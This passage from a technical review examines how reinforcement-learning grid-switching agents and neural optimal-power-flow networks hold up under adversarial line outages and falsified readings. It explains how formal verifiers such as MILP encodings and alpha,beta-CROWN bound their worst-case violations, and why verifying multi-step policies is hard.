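Testing every case amounts to a proof when there are few enough cases to test. With about ten lines to attack and 864 possible moments, a computer could check every case of one outage in one of these scenarios by running about 8,640 simulations. But the rules allow about 17 attacks per scenario. Even if the timing of the attacks and the loads are fixed, there are about 10^17 possible sequences of lines.

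In a smaller exhaustive check, Omnes and colleagues simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines at every step of 24 week-long scenarios and recorded whether any other line became overloaded. The best agent was clearly better prepared for these losses than the rest. Another agent had scored 52 in the competition environment, against 11 for a simple program that only reconnects lines, but it was mostly no better prepared than that program. The check recorded overloads before the agents could respond, so an agent that reacts well to outages could still do badly. Even so, an agent that survives random attacks does not necessarily keep the grid N-1 secure.

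### Training against a fixed adversary

Pan and colleagues used the adversary to improve the KAIST agent. They first trained the agent for 100 rounds without outages, because starting from a random network made training difficult. They then trained it for another 100 rounds while the adversary, whose policy stayed fixed, disconnected lines. Separate versions of the agent trained against the two random opponents. The table shows average steps survived out of 864, on the larger grid only.

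| Opponent in training | Tested with none | Tested with random | Tested with random, favouring high flows | Tested with learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring high flows | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary made the agent last about seven times as long under the same attack. The agent also completed all ten scenarios when they were run without outages, so the extra robustness did not make it perform worse in normal operation. The gain also shows that many of the earlier blackouts were avoidable, since a better policy kept the same grid running for longer. The improved agent still let the grid black out after 28 hours on average.

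Training with random outages showed no sign of helping agents withstand deliberately chosen ones. Against the learned adversary, agents trained with random outages lasted an average of 24 steps, compared with 46 for agents trained without outages. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only three trained models of each kind and the standard errors were 8 and 10 steps.

The defence has a gap because of the problem it solves. Let J(θ, θ′) be the agent's expected return when the agent has parameters θ and the adversary has parameters θ′. A robust agent would solve

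max over θ of [ min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ]

In this problem, the adversary always gets to respond to the agent's current policy. Pan and colleagues instead held the adversary at one setting, θ′₀, and solved the easier problem

max over θ of J(θ, θ′₀)

Suppose the original agent fails whenever it loses line A, so the adversary learns to cut line A. In training, the agent learns to keep A lightly loaded by sending more power down line B. The fixed adversary keeps cutting A, and the agent now survives every time, but it fails if it loses B. Only a new adversary, trained against the new policy, would be likely to expose this weakness.

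Omnes and colleagues point out that an agent robust to the optimal opponent is robust to all opponents. This is true by definition, because the optimal opponent is the one that does that agent the most damage. However, the optimal opponent can change whenever the agent does. Pan and colleagues left the full problem, in which agent and adversary train in turn, to future work. They cite evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that such training converges slowly and does not produce greater robustness.

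A more recent experiment measured how far robustness to one attack carries over to another. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained agents to control voltage on a 123-bus distribution network, the kind of local grid that delivers power to customers. Their adversaries falsified the agent's voltage readings by up to 0.1 pu but did not disconnect any lines. One attack calculated the false readings in a single step, and a stronger one refined them over 20 steps.

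An agent trained against the single-step attack had no voltage violations under that attack in 50 simulated days, but 257 under the stronger one. An agent trained against the stronger attack had none under either. That result covers only these two attacks, which both use the same kind of information about the agent's network and the same limit on false readings.

### Flow predictors with one line missing

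Line outages also reduce the accuracy of neural networks that predict power flows. These networks are a fast substitute for the power-flow calculation and do not control the grid. In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested whether such networks remain accurate under the N-1 criterion. The networks had been trained only on grids with every line in service. The researchers tested them on 2,000 grid states with all lines connected and 2,000 with one line missing.

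In tests of five networks on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, the mean squared error was 8 to 70 times as high when a line was missing. Because this measure squares each error, the typical error was roughly three to eight times as large. Errors tended to be larger when the missing line had been attached to a well-connected substation.

Training on data in which about one example in ten had a missing line reduced the best 14-bus network's error on new outage cases from 1.467 to 0.078, close to the 0.051 it had achieved on the intact grid. These errors are averages, so they set no limit on the error for any particular outage. That matters if a controller relies on such predictions, as Dogoulis and Cordy's 2026 agent does to narrow down its choice of actions.

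### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Newer agents give mixed results under random outages. Van der Sar and colleagues combined the best design choices from their experiments into one agent, which completed 94 per cent of its scenarios on the 14-bus grid. A similar agent they trained for the version with an opponent completed no scenarios and survived 8.6 per cent of the steps, but this opponent may have been too harsh for any agent.

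*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports much higher survival. Its agents learned to keep line loadings down while limiting both switching and departures from the original topology. They lasted for an average of 95 per cent of the scenario when there were no outages, 98 per cent with up to two random outages a day, and 90 per cent with up to four. The rise from 95 to 98 per cent is probably noise, but the agents coped with frequent outages.

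The choice of lines may explain part of the difference between such studies. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025), the opponent on the 14-bus grid can attack only four of the 20 lines. Each outage lasts four hours, and successive attacks start at least 12 hours apart. This opponent therefore does not test how an agent handles the unexpected loss of any of the other 16 lines.

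Tjhay and colleagues (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, trained an adversary against a 14-bus switching agent, but it falsified the agent's measurements instead of disconnecting lines. With random measurement errors, the agent mostly kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time. It did equally well against an attack that adjusted every reading by up to 10 per cent at every step. Against the trained adversary, which had learned when and how to interfere, reward and survival time both fell below 30 per cent of normal. This adversary had a slight advantage in the comparison because it could also replace readings with zeros or very large numbers. Still, a test with only the first two kinds of error would have made the agent look robust.

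None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 trained an adversary to choose line outages against its agent, so it is unclear whether newer switching agents would withstand one any better than the PARL agent did. High scores on ordinary scenarios do not help settle this. The agent of Zetto and colleagues survived 98.43 per cent of steps, but the PARL agent had survived 100 per cent before the learned adversary made it fail in 35 minutes.

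## Checking optimal-power-flow networks over every load in a range

Setting an upper limit on the worst case requires a proof, and researchers have proved such limits for neural networks whose task is simpler than switching lines. These networks estimate the solution to the optimal power flow (OPF) problem, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and stay within the grid's limits.

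OPF networks are trained by supervised learning, not by trial and error. A conventional optimisation program solves thousands of examples, and training adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the program's. The trained network receives the loads and returns one set of settings, so a proof does not have to track how one decision affects the next, as it would for a policy that acts repeatedly. Anything that makes OPF networks hard to verify will also make a reinforcement-learning policy hard to verify, because the policy is usually the same kind of neural network.

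OPF networks are attractive because they are fast. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks that find a complete grid state 40 to 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver. But these networks can give answers that break the grid's limits, and they have too many inputs to test exhaustively. The largest grid in the study has 503 loads, each with an active and a reactive part, so its networks have 1,006 inputs.

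### Turning a neural network into inequalities

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units (short for "rectified linear unit"). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs

y = max(0, z)

The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to maximise, but different loads turn on different units.

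Suppose that z can only lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. A variable b, which must be either 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·b
y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. With these inequalities for every unit and the range of loads as constraints, finding the largest possible violation becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers can handle it.

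A network with 150 units that can switch on or off has 2^150 possible patterns, or about 10^45. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking every pattern. The solver first lets every b take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy, but it lets y lie anywhere in the triangle between the unit's two straight pieces and the line joining their ends, so the answer is only an upper limit on the true violation. The solver then picks one unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, which tightens the limit in each. It drops any case whose upper limit is below a violation it has already found, and keeps splitting the rest.

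Finding the exact maximum is still NP-hard, but with enough time, branch and bound always finishes.

A family of methods called CROWN starts from a cheaper calculation. It encloses each unit between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

Combining these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the loads, one always above the network's output and one always below it. Computing their extremes takes almost no time, but the functions may lie far from the output. α-CROWN searches for the slopes α that give the tightest bounds, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound. GenBaB extends this to split curved functions, such as the squares and products in the exact equations for alternating current. The combined program, α,β-CROWN, can report that a property holds, find an input that breaks it, or run out of time.

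### A peak that a hundred tests can miss

A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to show how tests and proofs can disagree. Let x be a load between 0.6 and 1.0 of its nominal value, and suppose the network's answer breaks a limit by

f(x) = 200·max(0, x − 0.800) − 400·max(0, x − 0.801) + 200·max(0, x − 0.802)

This violation is zero at almost every load. It starts to rise at 0.800, reaches 0.2 at 0.801, and returns to zero at 0.802. Its average over the whole range is 0.0005.

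The peak covers 0.002 of a range that is 0.4 wide, so a random test has a 0.5 per cent chance of landing on it. The probability that a hundred random tests all miss it is 0.995^100, or about 0.61. If they all miss, the tester would report a largest violation of zero.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to get a guaranteed limit, finds the range of each term separately and adds the extremes. The first term is at most 200 × 0.2 = 40, the second at most 0, and the third at most 200 × 0.198 = 39.6. The total is 79.6, about 400 times the true maximum. The calculation is correct, but it combines values that never occur together. The first and third terms are largest when x is 1.0, while the second is zero only when x is 0.801 or less.

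CROWN's lines keep some of the connection between the terms. The two positive terms need upper lines and the negative term needs a lower line, which gives

f(x) ≤ 199(x − 0.6) − 400α(x − 0.801)

If α is 0, the right-hand side is largest at x = 1.0, where it is again 79.6. If α is 0.4975, the terms in x cancel and the limit is about 40 at every load, which is the lowest maximum any slope can give.

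Splitting the range at 0.800, 0.801 and 0.802, where the function bends, removes the error. The function is a straight line on each of the four pieces, so its maximum on each piece is at an endpoint. The four maxima are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 random tests | Probably no violation found |
| Interval arithmetic | At most 79.6 |
| CROWN lines with the best slope | At most about 40 |
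| Splitting at the three bends | Exactly 0.2 |

This network would be acceptable to an operator who could tolerate a violation of 0.5, but only splitting would prove that it stays within that limit. If the limit were 0.1, the network would be unacceptable, but most testers who ran a hundred random tests would still approve it.

With one input, tests spaced 0.0005 apart would also have found the peak. Neither testing that finely nor splitting every unit is feasible with a thousand inputs, so a practical verifier has to choose which units to split. It may run out of time while most of them are still bounded only by loose lines.

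### Exact worst cases for linear grid models

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied the exact encoding to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classified operating states as safe or unsafe, for example by whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing certain lines, but did not choose generator settings.

The size of the network affected how long verification took. The classifier for a grid with 162 buses (the nodes of a grid model) had 400 ReLU units, and the solver had not finished checking it after 50 minutes. The researchers then retrained the network with 80 per cent of its weights set to zero, and the solver finished in 22 seconds. The sparser network was slightly more accurate on test data, at 99.7 per cent compared with 99.3 per cent. Designers can therefore make a network much easier to verify by setting many of its weights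 to zero, sometimes without losing accuracy.

A proof can establish which label a classifier gives without establishing that the label is correct. On a 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis started from a state with minimal load and generation and calculated how far every input could move before the label "safe" could change. For the thinned network, the distance was 32.7 per cent of each input's range, but the region that was actually safe extended only to about 31.7 per cent. The proof was correct, and it revealed that the classifier labels some unsafe states between these two limits as safe.

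A year later, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied the encoding to networks that predict generator settings. They used the linear DC power flow, so every equation fitted into a mixed-integer linear program. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. They excluded higher loads because these often left the OPF problem with no solution, and so no correct answer for a network to give.

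The networks had three layers of 50 units, with 80 per cent of the weights set to zero. For each grid, the team compared the largest violation found in 100,000 sampled load patterns, including the training data, with the exact worst case over the whole range. The figures below show line overloads, averaged over five trained networks.

| Grid | Largest overload in the samples (MW) | Exact worst case (MW) |
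|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the true worst overload was 33 times the largest one in the samples. The solver ran until its upper and lower bounds on the worst overload met, so none of this difference comes from loose bounds. It also returned the load pattern that causes the worst overload. On the 57-bus grid, the same method proved that no load pattern in the range could overload any line.

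The worst cases lay at the edge of the load range, where random samples rarely fall. If 99 loads of equal size vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent, their total will almost always be between about 76 and 84 per cent. Venzke and colleagues therefore suggested training a network on a wider range than the one in which it will operate. On three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of the operating range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

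On average, the solver took 1.4 minutes to find the worst violations, after 3.4 minutes spent narrowing the limits l and u for each unit. The team also wanted to know how far the network's settings could be from the optimal ones. Working that out means solving a second optimisation problem inside the first, and on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids the solver could not find the exact answer within three hours.

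In later work, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) built the grid's equations into the training of OPF networks and obtained smaller worst-case violations than with conventional networks, as reported in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*. To make verification faster, *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adapted α,β-CROWN to OPF networks by rewriting a whole set of possible violations as extra ReLU layers, so that one run of the verifier could find the worst of them.

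### AC networks with up to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues replaced the linear approximation with the exact AC equations. They compared two designs on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses.

The "power" network predicts the output and voltage of each generator, and a conventional power-flow program then calculates the rest of the grid. The settings are always consistent with the demand, but the program works by repeated approximation, so it gives CROWN no formula for calculating bounds on the results. The team could therefore certify only the network's direct outputs, not line flows or the voltages at buses without generators.

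The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus. Line flows and generator outputs then follow from formulas, so the verifier can bound all of them.

The team generated 55,000 load patterns for each grid, with loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal, and kept 5,000 of them for testing. They trained each network twice. The ordinary version learned from the solved examples, with penalties whenever an example broke a limit. The other version had an additional penalty:

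total loss = ordinary loss + Λ × (average certified bound on each type of violation)

Here Λ is the weight on the penalty. CROWN recalculates the bounds during training, so the penalty covers the whole range of loads, including patterns that never occur in the examples. For the first 50 passes through the data, the network learns only from the examples. Training then adds penalties on voltages and line currents, and after 300 passes it adds penalties on generator output.

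Tightening the ranges of voltage and current first helps because power is voltage times current. A verifier bounds power above and below with flat planes, and the largest gap between a plane and the true value is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Halving both ranges therefore cuts that gap to a quarter of its size.

The table shows results for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid. Each figure is the largest violation of a limit, in pu.

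| | Ordinary training: largest in tests | Ordinary training: certified bound | Worst-case training: largest in tests | Worst-case training: certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 3,559 | 0.54 | 6.72 |
| Bus voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

If 1 pu is 100 MW, the usual base for these test grids, 3,820 pu is 382,000 MW, or 29 times the nominal demand of the whole grid. A guarantee that a generator will exceed its limit by no more than that is useless. After worst-case training, the bound is 466 MW, about 3.5 per cent of nominal demand.

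Testing would not have shown this improvement, because the largest active power violation in the tests hardly changed and the largest reactive power and voltage violations grew. Training took moderately longer, 28 hours instead of 20.

Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints of these networks, meaning that they computed a certified bound on how far each constraint could be violated. The bound reached zero, ruling out violations, in only two cases, both after worst-case training: line flows for the 57-bus voltage network and generator voltages for the 118-bus power network.

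For bus voltage on the 793-bus grid, the bound of 0.35 pu is much wider than the usual margin. If the limits are 0.9 and 1.1 pu, the proof does not rule out voltages as low as 0.55 pu or as high as 1.45 pu. The team accepts that this bound may have to fall further before operators can use such networks widely.

The team is less worried about the generator bounds, because an operator can clamp a generator's setting to its permitted range. But if the neural network sets a generator 466 MW above its maximum, clamping means that other generators have to supply the difference, and the proof no longer covers the resulting flows and voltages. A guarantee for the clamped system would have to include the clamp and whatever makes up the shortfall.

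The proof also does not cover whether the network's answer meets demand. The voltages it predicts imply a load at every bus, which may differ from the load customers actually draw. In the tests, the difference for active power was only about 1 per cent over the whole 793-bus grid, but at individual buses it averaged about 10 per cent after ordinary training and 15 per cent after worst-case training. Training penalised these mismatches, but the team reported no certified bound on them. A predicted state could therefore satisfy every certified limit even if the grid could never actually be in that state.

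### How much of the gap is real

For the ordinary 793-bus network, a test produced a generator power violation of 0.75 pu, and the proof shows that the worst possible violation is at most 3,820 pu. This wide gap could have several explanations, with different consequences for an operator.

The large bounds on generator power violations are probably well above the true worst cases. Giraud and colleagues attribute the size of these bounds to their time limits and to the lines that enclose each unit. They allowed 100 seconds for each search on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. α,β-CROWN can only check whether a violation stays below a given threshold, so the team ran it repeatedly, halving the interval of possible thresholds each time. When a check ran out of time, the search moved on to higher thresholds.

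Suppose the true worst-case violation is 1 pu and the search starts with a range of 0 to 8 pu. The verifier proves that the violation stays below 4 but runs out of time trying to prove 2. It then proves a bound of 3 but runs out of time on 2.5. The search reports 3, although a longer run might have proved 2 or even 1.1. The reported bound is always valid, but how tight it is depends on how long the verifier ran.

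As the load range shrank, nearly all the certified violations for the power networks fell close to zero, but large ones remained for the voltage networks even in very small ranges. The researchers attribute these remaining violations to the chain of nonlinear formulas between the predicted voltages and the quantities they wanted to bound.

Part of the gap may arise because the test data and the proof cover different sets of loads. In the test data, loads tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, as they might during a cold spell. The proof covers every combination, including one in which a town draws 60 per cent of its nominal load while each of its neighbours draws 100 per cent. A violation at such a combination would be real, but the combination might never occur. An operator who could show that such combinations are impossible could exclude them from X and get a smaller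 bound. But the guarantee would then depend on the assumption that they never occur, which an unusual event such as a local factory shutdown could break.

The rest of the gap is real failures that the tests missed, and these can be large. Venzke and colleagues' exact results for the 118-bus grid showed a real gap of a factor of 33.

Deliberately searching for bad inputs to the AC networks of Giraud and colleagues would help to show how much of their gap is real, because any violation larger than those in the tests would narrow the gap from below. Some of the 3,820 pu may be real rather than looseness in the bound. The team calculates that on a line with very low impedance, a voltage error of only 0.01 pu produces a current error of about 50 pu, so a network whose voltages look accurate can still imply absurd flows.

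The same uncertainty affects the improvement from worst-case training. The training penalizes CROWN's bound, which can fall because the network's real worst case shrinks or because the network becomes easier to enclose between straight lines. Giraud and colleagues argue that their networks learned the correct solutions more precisely, since costs stayed close to optimal. This is plausible, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it, because the true worst case of the ordinary network is unknown. Whatever made the bound fall, an operator still knows that, for every load in the range, the answer from the network with worst-case training exceeds a generator's limit by at most 4.66 pu.

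Averaging the bounds in the penalty also has a drawback, because training can lower the average by reducing many generators' bounds a little while leaving one bound large. On the 118-bus grid, the certified violation was below 0.5 per cent of capacity for more than 70 per cent of the generator constraints, but one generator had a bound of 10.8 per cent. A penalty on the largest bound would target that generator directly.

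Larger networks will be harder to check. The 793-bus voltage network has 750 ReLU units, which is small by the standards of machine learning. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on using α,β-CROWN for controllers, notes that many earlier verification methods either depend on special structure or scale poorly to larger systems.

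### Certificates for one topology

All the OPF certificates described so far cover a range of loads but assume that the grid's connections stay fixed. Venzke and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Giraud and colleagues build it into their formulas, which use a single admittance matrix for each grid. This matrix records which buses are connected and how easily current flows between them, so it changes whenever a line trips or an operator splits a substation. The certificate then no longer applies, even if every load is still within the certified range.

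The networks cannot adapt either, because their only inputs are the loads. A voltage network would predict the same voltages whether or not a particular line was in service.

One solution is to repeat the proof for each topology. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so at 100 seconds per search it would take about five hours to bound one quantity for each single-line outage. Covering all 17,205 pairs of outages would take about 20 days on one computer, and many computers could share the work. These times are manageable, though substation splits would add many more cases. The bounds would probably be poor unless the neural network had also learned to handle outages, which would require including information about the topology in its inputs.

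For the 2019 classifiers, the labels reflected outages instead: a state was labelled safe only if the grid could also withstand the loss of certain lines. The classifier's input still described an intact grid, and the proof covered only the classifier's prediction of what an outage would do.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied neural networks that change a grid's topology by choosing which power lines to switch off. A utility may do this when wildfire risk is high, so that the lines cannot start a fire. Choosing the lines that reduce this risk while cutting off the fewest customers takes more than 15 hours of computation on the 118-bus grid. The team trained neural networks to imitate the solutions and asked how much demand could go unserved if an operator followed the networks' recommendations.

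The operator can respond to each switching decision by redispatching generators, so the question has two levels:

maximum over loads and fire risks of [ minimum over generator settings of (unserved demand) ]

The researchers simplified the inner problem to merge the two levels into one, then used a standard solver to search for bad inputs. Loads could vary by 25 per cent in either direction. They tried four sizes of neural network on each of three grids, and in all 12 cases the solver found an input that left more demand unserved than the worst of 100 random samples, from 15 per cent more to 3.6 times as much. Each search took at most about half a minute, even for networks with nearly 10 million parameters.

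The method is this fast because it does not compute an upper bound on the worst case. The solver searches for a local maximum, so a worse input may exist, and the simplified power-flow equations tend to understate the unserved demand. Chevalier and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the worst case and leave a certified upper bound to future work.

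## Verifying a policy that acts many times in a row

Proofs about OPF networks concern a single answer, but a control policy acts repeatedly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follows from a starting state. Other methods map the part of the input space where the policy fails.

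### Three questions about the same policy

The simplest question is whether one decision is safe. Let f be the policy's neural network, X a set of observations, and Y the set of outputs that count as unsafe. The policy breaks the rule if

there is an x in X such that f(x) is in Y

The survey's example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading that the obstacle could produce, allowing for noise, and Y contains the outputs for which "forward" scores at least as high as "left" and "right". A grid operator might require that a policy never disconnect line B while line A is out of service. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check this rule without a model of the grid, because the rule concerns only the neural network's inputs and outputs. But someone must first use power-flow calculations to work out which actions are unsafe for which observations.

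Verifiers that work with bounds compute a set R that contains every output the network can produce from X, and usually some that it can't. The result can be any of the following:

- R and Y do not overlap, so the policy is safe throughout X.
- R lies entirely inside Y, so every observation in X leads to an unsafe output.
- R and Y partly overlap, so the check is inconclusive.

The survey's formal definition of this method gives only the condition under which a violation is certain, which is that R lies inside Y. A proof of safety requires that R and Y do not overlap. For example, suppose outputs above 0.8 are unsafe and the true outputs range from 0.2 to 0.6. If R ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the policy is safe but the calculation has not proved it. The verifier then has to split X and compute tighter bounds for each part.

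A trajectory is safe if it never enters an unsafe state. The survey requires s_t to stay outside the unsafe set for every t ≥ 0, from every starting state in a set X₀. This has the same form as the guarantee defined earlier, but with no final step. Checking it requires a model of the grid, which a one-step check does not. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

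Rules that involve time add to the state the analysis must track. For *RL2Grid*'s rule on prolonged overloads, it must record whether each line has been overloaded for zero, one or two steps. For 186 lines, that gives 3^186 combinations, or about 6 × 10^88, in addition to the rest of the state. Most of these combinations would never occur, but the analysis has to show that they can't.

Engineers may also want to know where the policy fails. The answer is the set

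Γ = all x in X for which f(x) is in Y

If Γ is empty, every decision in X is safe. If it isn't, engineers can retrain the policy on the observations in Γ or hand control to something else when they occur.

### How a correct bound becomes useless

Let x be the deviation of some quantity, such as frequency, from its target. Suppose that it grows by 20 per cent a step without control, and that the policy's action u is added to it:

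x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.5x(t)

Substituting the policy into the first equation gives x(t+1) = 0.7x(t). A deviation of 1 therefore shrinks to 0.7^10, or about 0.028, after ten steps.

Now suppose an analysis computes the ranges of x and u separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Both ranges are exact, but adding them as if they were independent gives a largest possible deviation of 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. This sum combines x = 1 with an action of +0.5, although the policy would choose −0.5 in that state. The analysis then starts the next step from this inflated range and widens it again.

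| Step | True largest deviation | Bound that treats x and u as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 202 |

After ten steps, the bound is about 7,000 times the true value. A better one-step verifier would not help, because the range for u was already exact.

Splitting the starting range into pieces helps, but it takes a lot of computation. Proving that the deviation is below 0.1 after ten steps would take about 2,800 pieces. A system with four such variables that needed equally small pieces in each would take 2,800^4 pieces, or about 6 × 10^13.

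A better solution is to keep track of how u depends on x. A neural network is rarely an exact straight line, but a verifier can enclose it between two parallel ones:

u = −0.5x + e, where e is between −ε and ε

The largest possible deviation, r, now follows r(t+1) = 0.7r(t) + ε. With ε = 0.03, the bound after ten steps is about 0.125, and it keeps falling towards 0.1. Taylor models extend this idea by describing the state as a polynomial plus a small interval for the error.

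The polynomials grow quickly with the number of variables. A quadratic in four variables has 15 coefficients, but an agent on a 118-bus grid observes 4,295 variables, and a quadratic in that many has about 9.2 million coefficients for each output. The error bound ε also has to hold over the whole set of possible states. Over a wide set, the network is more nonlinear and a simple polynomial fits it less well, so the verifier may still have to split the set.

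In this example, the dependence also allows a proof that the system stays safe indefinitely. Without the error term, every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.7 and 0.7. Since the new range lies inside the old one, the same argument applies at every later step. Lyapunov proofs use a related idea.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) measured how dependence between state variables affects the verification of policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by a neural network. In one task, a policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. When they described the possible states with rectangles, which give height and speed separate ranges, they could prove only that the probability of failure was at most 0.63. With octagons, which also limit combinations of height and speed, they proved that it was zero,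 and the calculation took 33 minutes instead of 30.

Extra computation could partly make up for the simpler shape. The rectangle analysis had saved time by merging sets of states that lay inside earlier ones. Without this merging, its bound fell to 0.006, but the calculation took 91 minutes. More flexible shapes did not always help. In a car-following task, octagons gave a bound of 0.078, while polyhedra with specially chosen sides gave 0.47 at the same precision setting.

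All these tasks were tiny. Within a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker could typically check at most 20 steps for the ball, seven for the car and six for a pendulum. An *RL2Grid* scenario has about 8,600 steps.

Some methods need less computation. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) build a larger system that tracks lower and upper bounds on the original system's state. One simulated trajectory of the larger system then encloses all the trajectories of the original. The enclosure is still a box, so it cannot describe how the variables depend on one another.

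### Mapping the observations that lead to unsafe actions

Finding all of Γ is harder than finding one unsafe input. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Marzari and colleagues compare exact and approximate methods on several small policies. The tasks include avoiding aircraft collisions (VCAS), balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and joining another aircraft in formation (Dubin's rejoin).

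| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 32.4 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 4.5 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 66 |

On VCAS, the approximate methods were roughly 500 to 21,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but they missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region. That is accurate enough for choosing where to retrain a policy, but not for a guarantee, because an observation outside the mapped region may still lead to an unsafe action. A guarantee requires a map that contains all of Γ, even if it also includes some safe observations. Methods that compute such outer maps exist, but according to the survey, they scale poorly to large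 policies.

Cutting the range of each of CartPole's four state variables in half gives 16 boxes, but doing the same for the 4,295 variables of a 118-bus agent would give about 10^1293. This comparison makes checking a single decision look harder than it is. α,β-CROWN can split a network's units instead of its inputs, which allowed it to bound the outputs of OPF networks with 1,006 inputs. One-step checks on a 118-bus agent may therefore be feasible, although computing an exact map of its unsafe inputs almost certainly isn't.

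### What makes grid policies harder to verify

Many inputs in the switching tasks of Marchesini and colleagues, such as busbar numbers, are discrete. A verifier that lets a busbar number vary between 1 and 2 will include values such as 1.5, which match no real connection. It may then report a violation that could never happen. Fixing every connection avoids this but requires a separate proof for each grid topology.

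Over several steps, the agent also changes the topology. If the policy would split a substation in some of the possible states at a given step and wait in others, the analysis has to follow both branches. If this happened at every step, there would be 4,096 branches after an hour. The analysis cannot simply merge branches with different topologies, because each topology has its own power-flow equations.

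Redispatch suits these methods better because the policy outputs one continuous number for each generator, and the grid's connections stay the same unless a line fails.

Some policies use a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next. Such a policy's action depends on past observations as well as the current one, so a proof has to cover every hidden state that a real history could produce. Bounding each number separately includes many combinations that no history produces.

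Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how much these impossible combinations matter. Their robots had to cross small maps without hitting obstacles. On a map of 4 × 4 squares, randomly chosen hidden states led to an unsafe action 24 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise hidden states that the policy could reach. Among those, the figure was 1.4 per cent, in line with an exact calculation.

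The exact calculation took almost four minutes on that map and had not finished after 45 minutes on a 16 × 16 map. The sampling method took a few hundredths of a second on both, but it gives an estimate instead of a proof. On the larger map, it estimated the share of unsafe hidden states at 0.79 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.61 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. At that confidence level, the true share could be as low as zero or as high as 3.4 per cent. The estimate also depends on how many of the possible histories the robot encountered in training.

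Rare failures need far more samples. For a margin of error m and a probability δ that the estimate falls outside it, the sampling part of the calculation needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2m²)

At 99 per cent confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 26,500 samples. A margin of 0.01 percentage points takes 265 million.

Several policies may share control of a large grid. Marzari and colleagues define a team of cooperating policies as committing a violation when at least one of its members does, which lets a verifier check each policy separately. They leave open when such checks are enough to show that the whole team is safe. Suppose that a line has 40 MW of spare capacity and that two policies can each take an action that sends another 30 MW down it. Each action is safe alone, but the two together overload the line.

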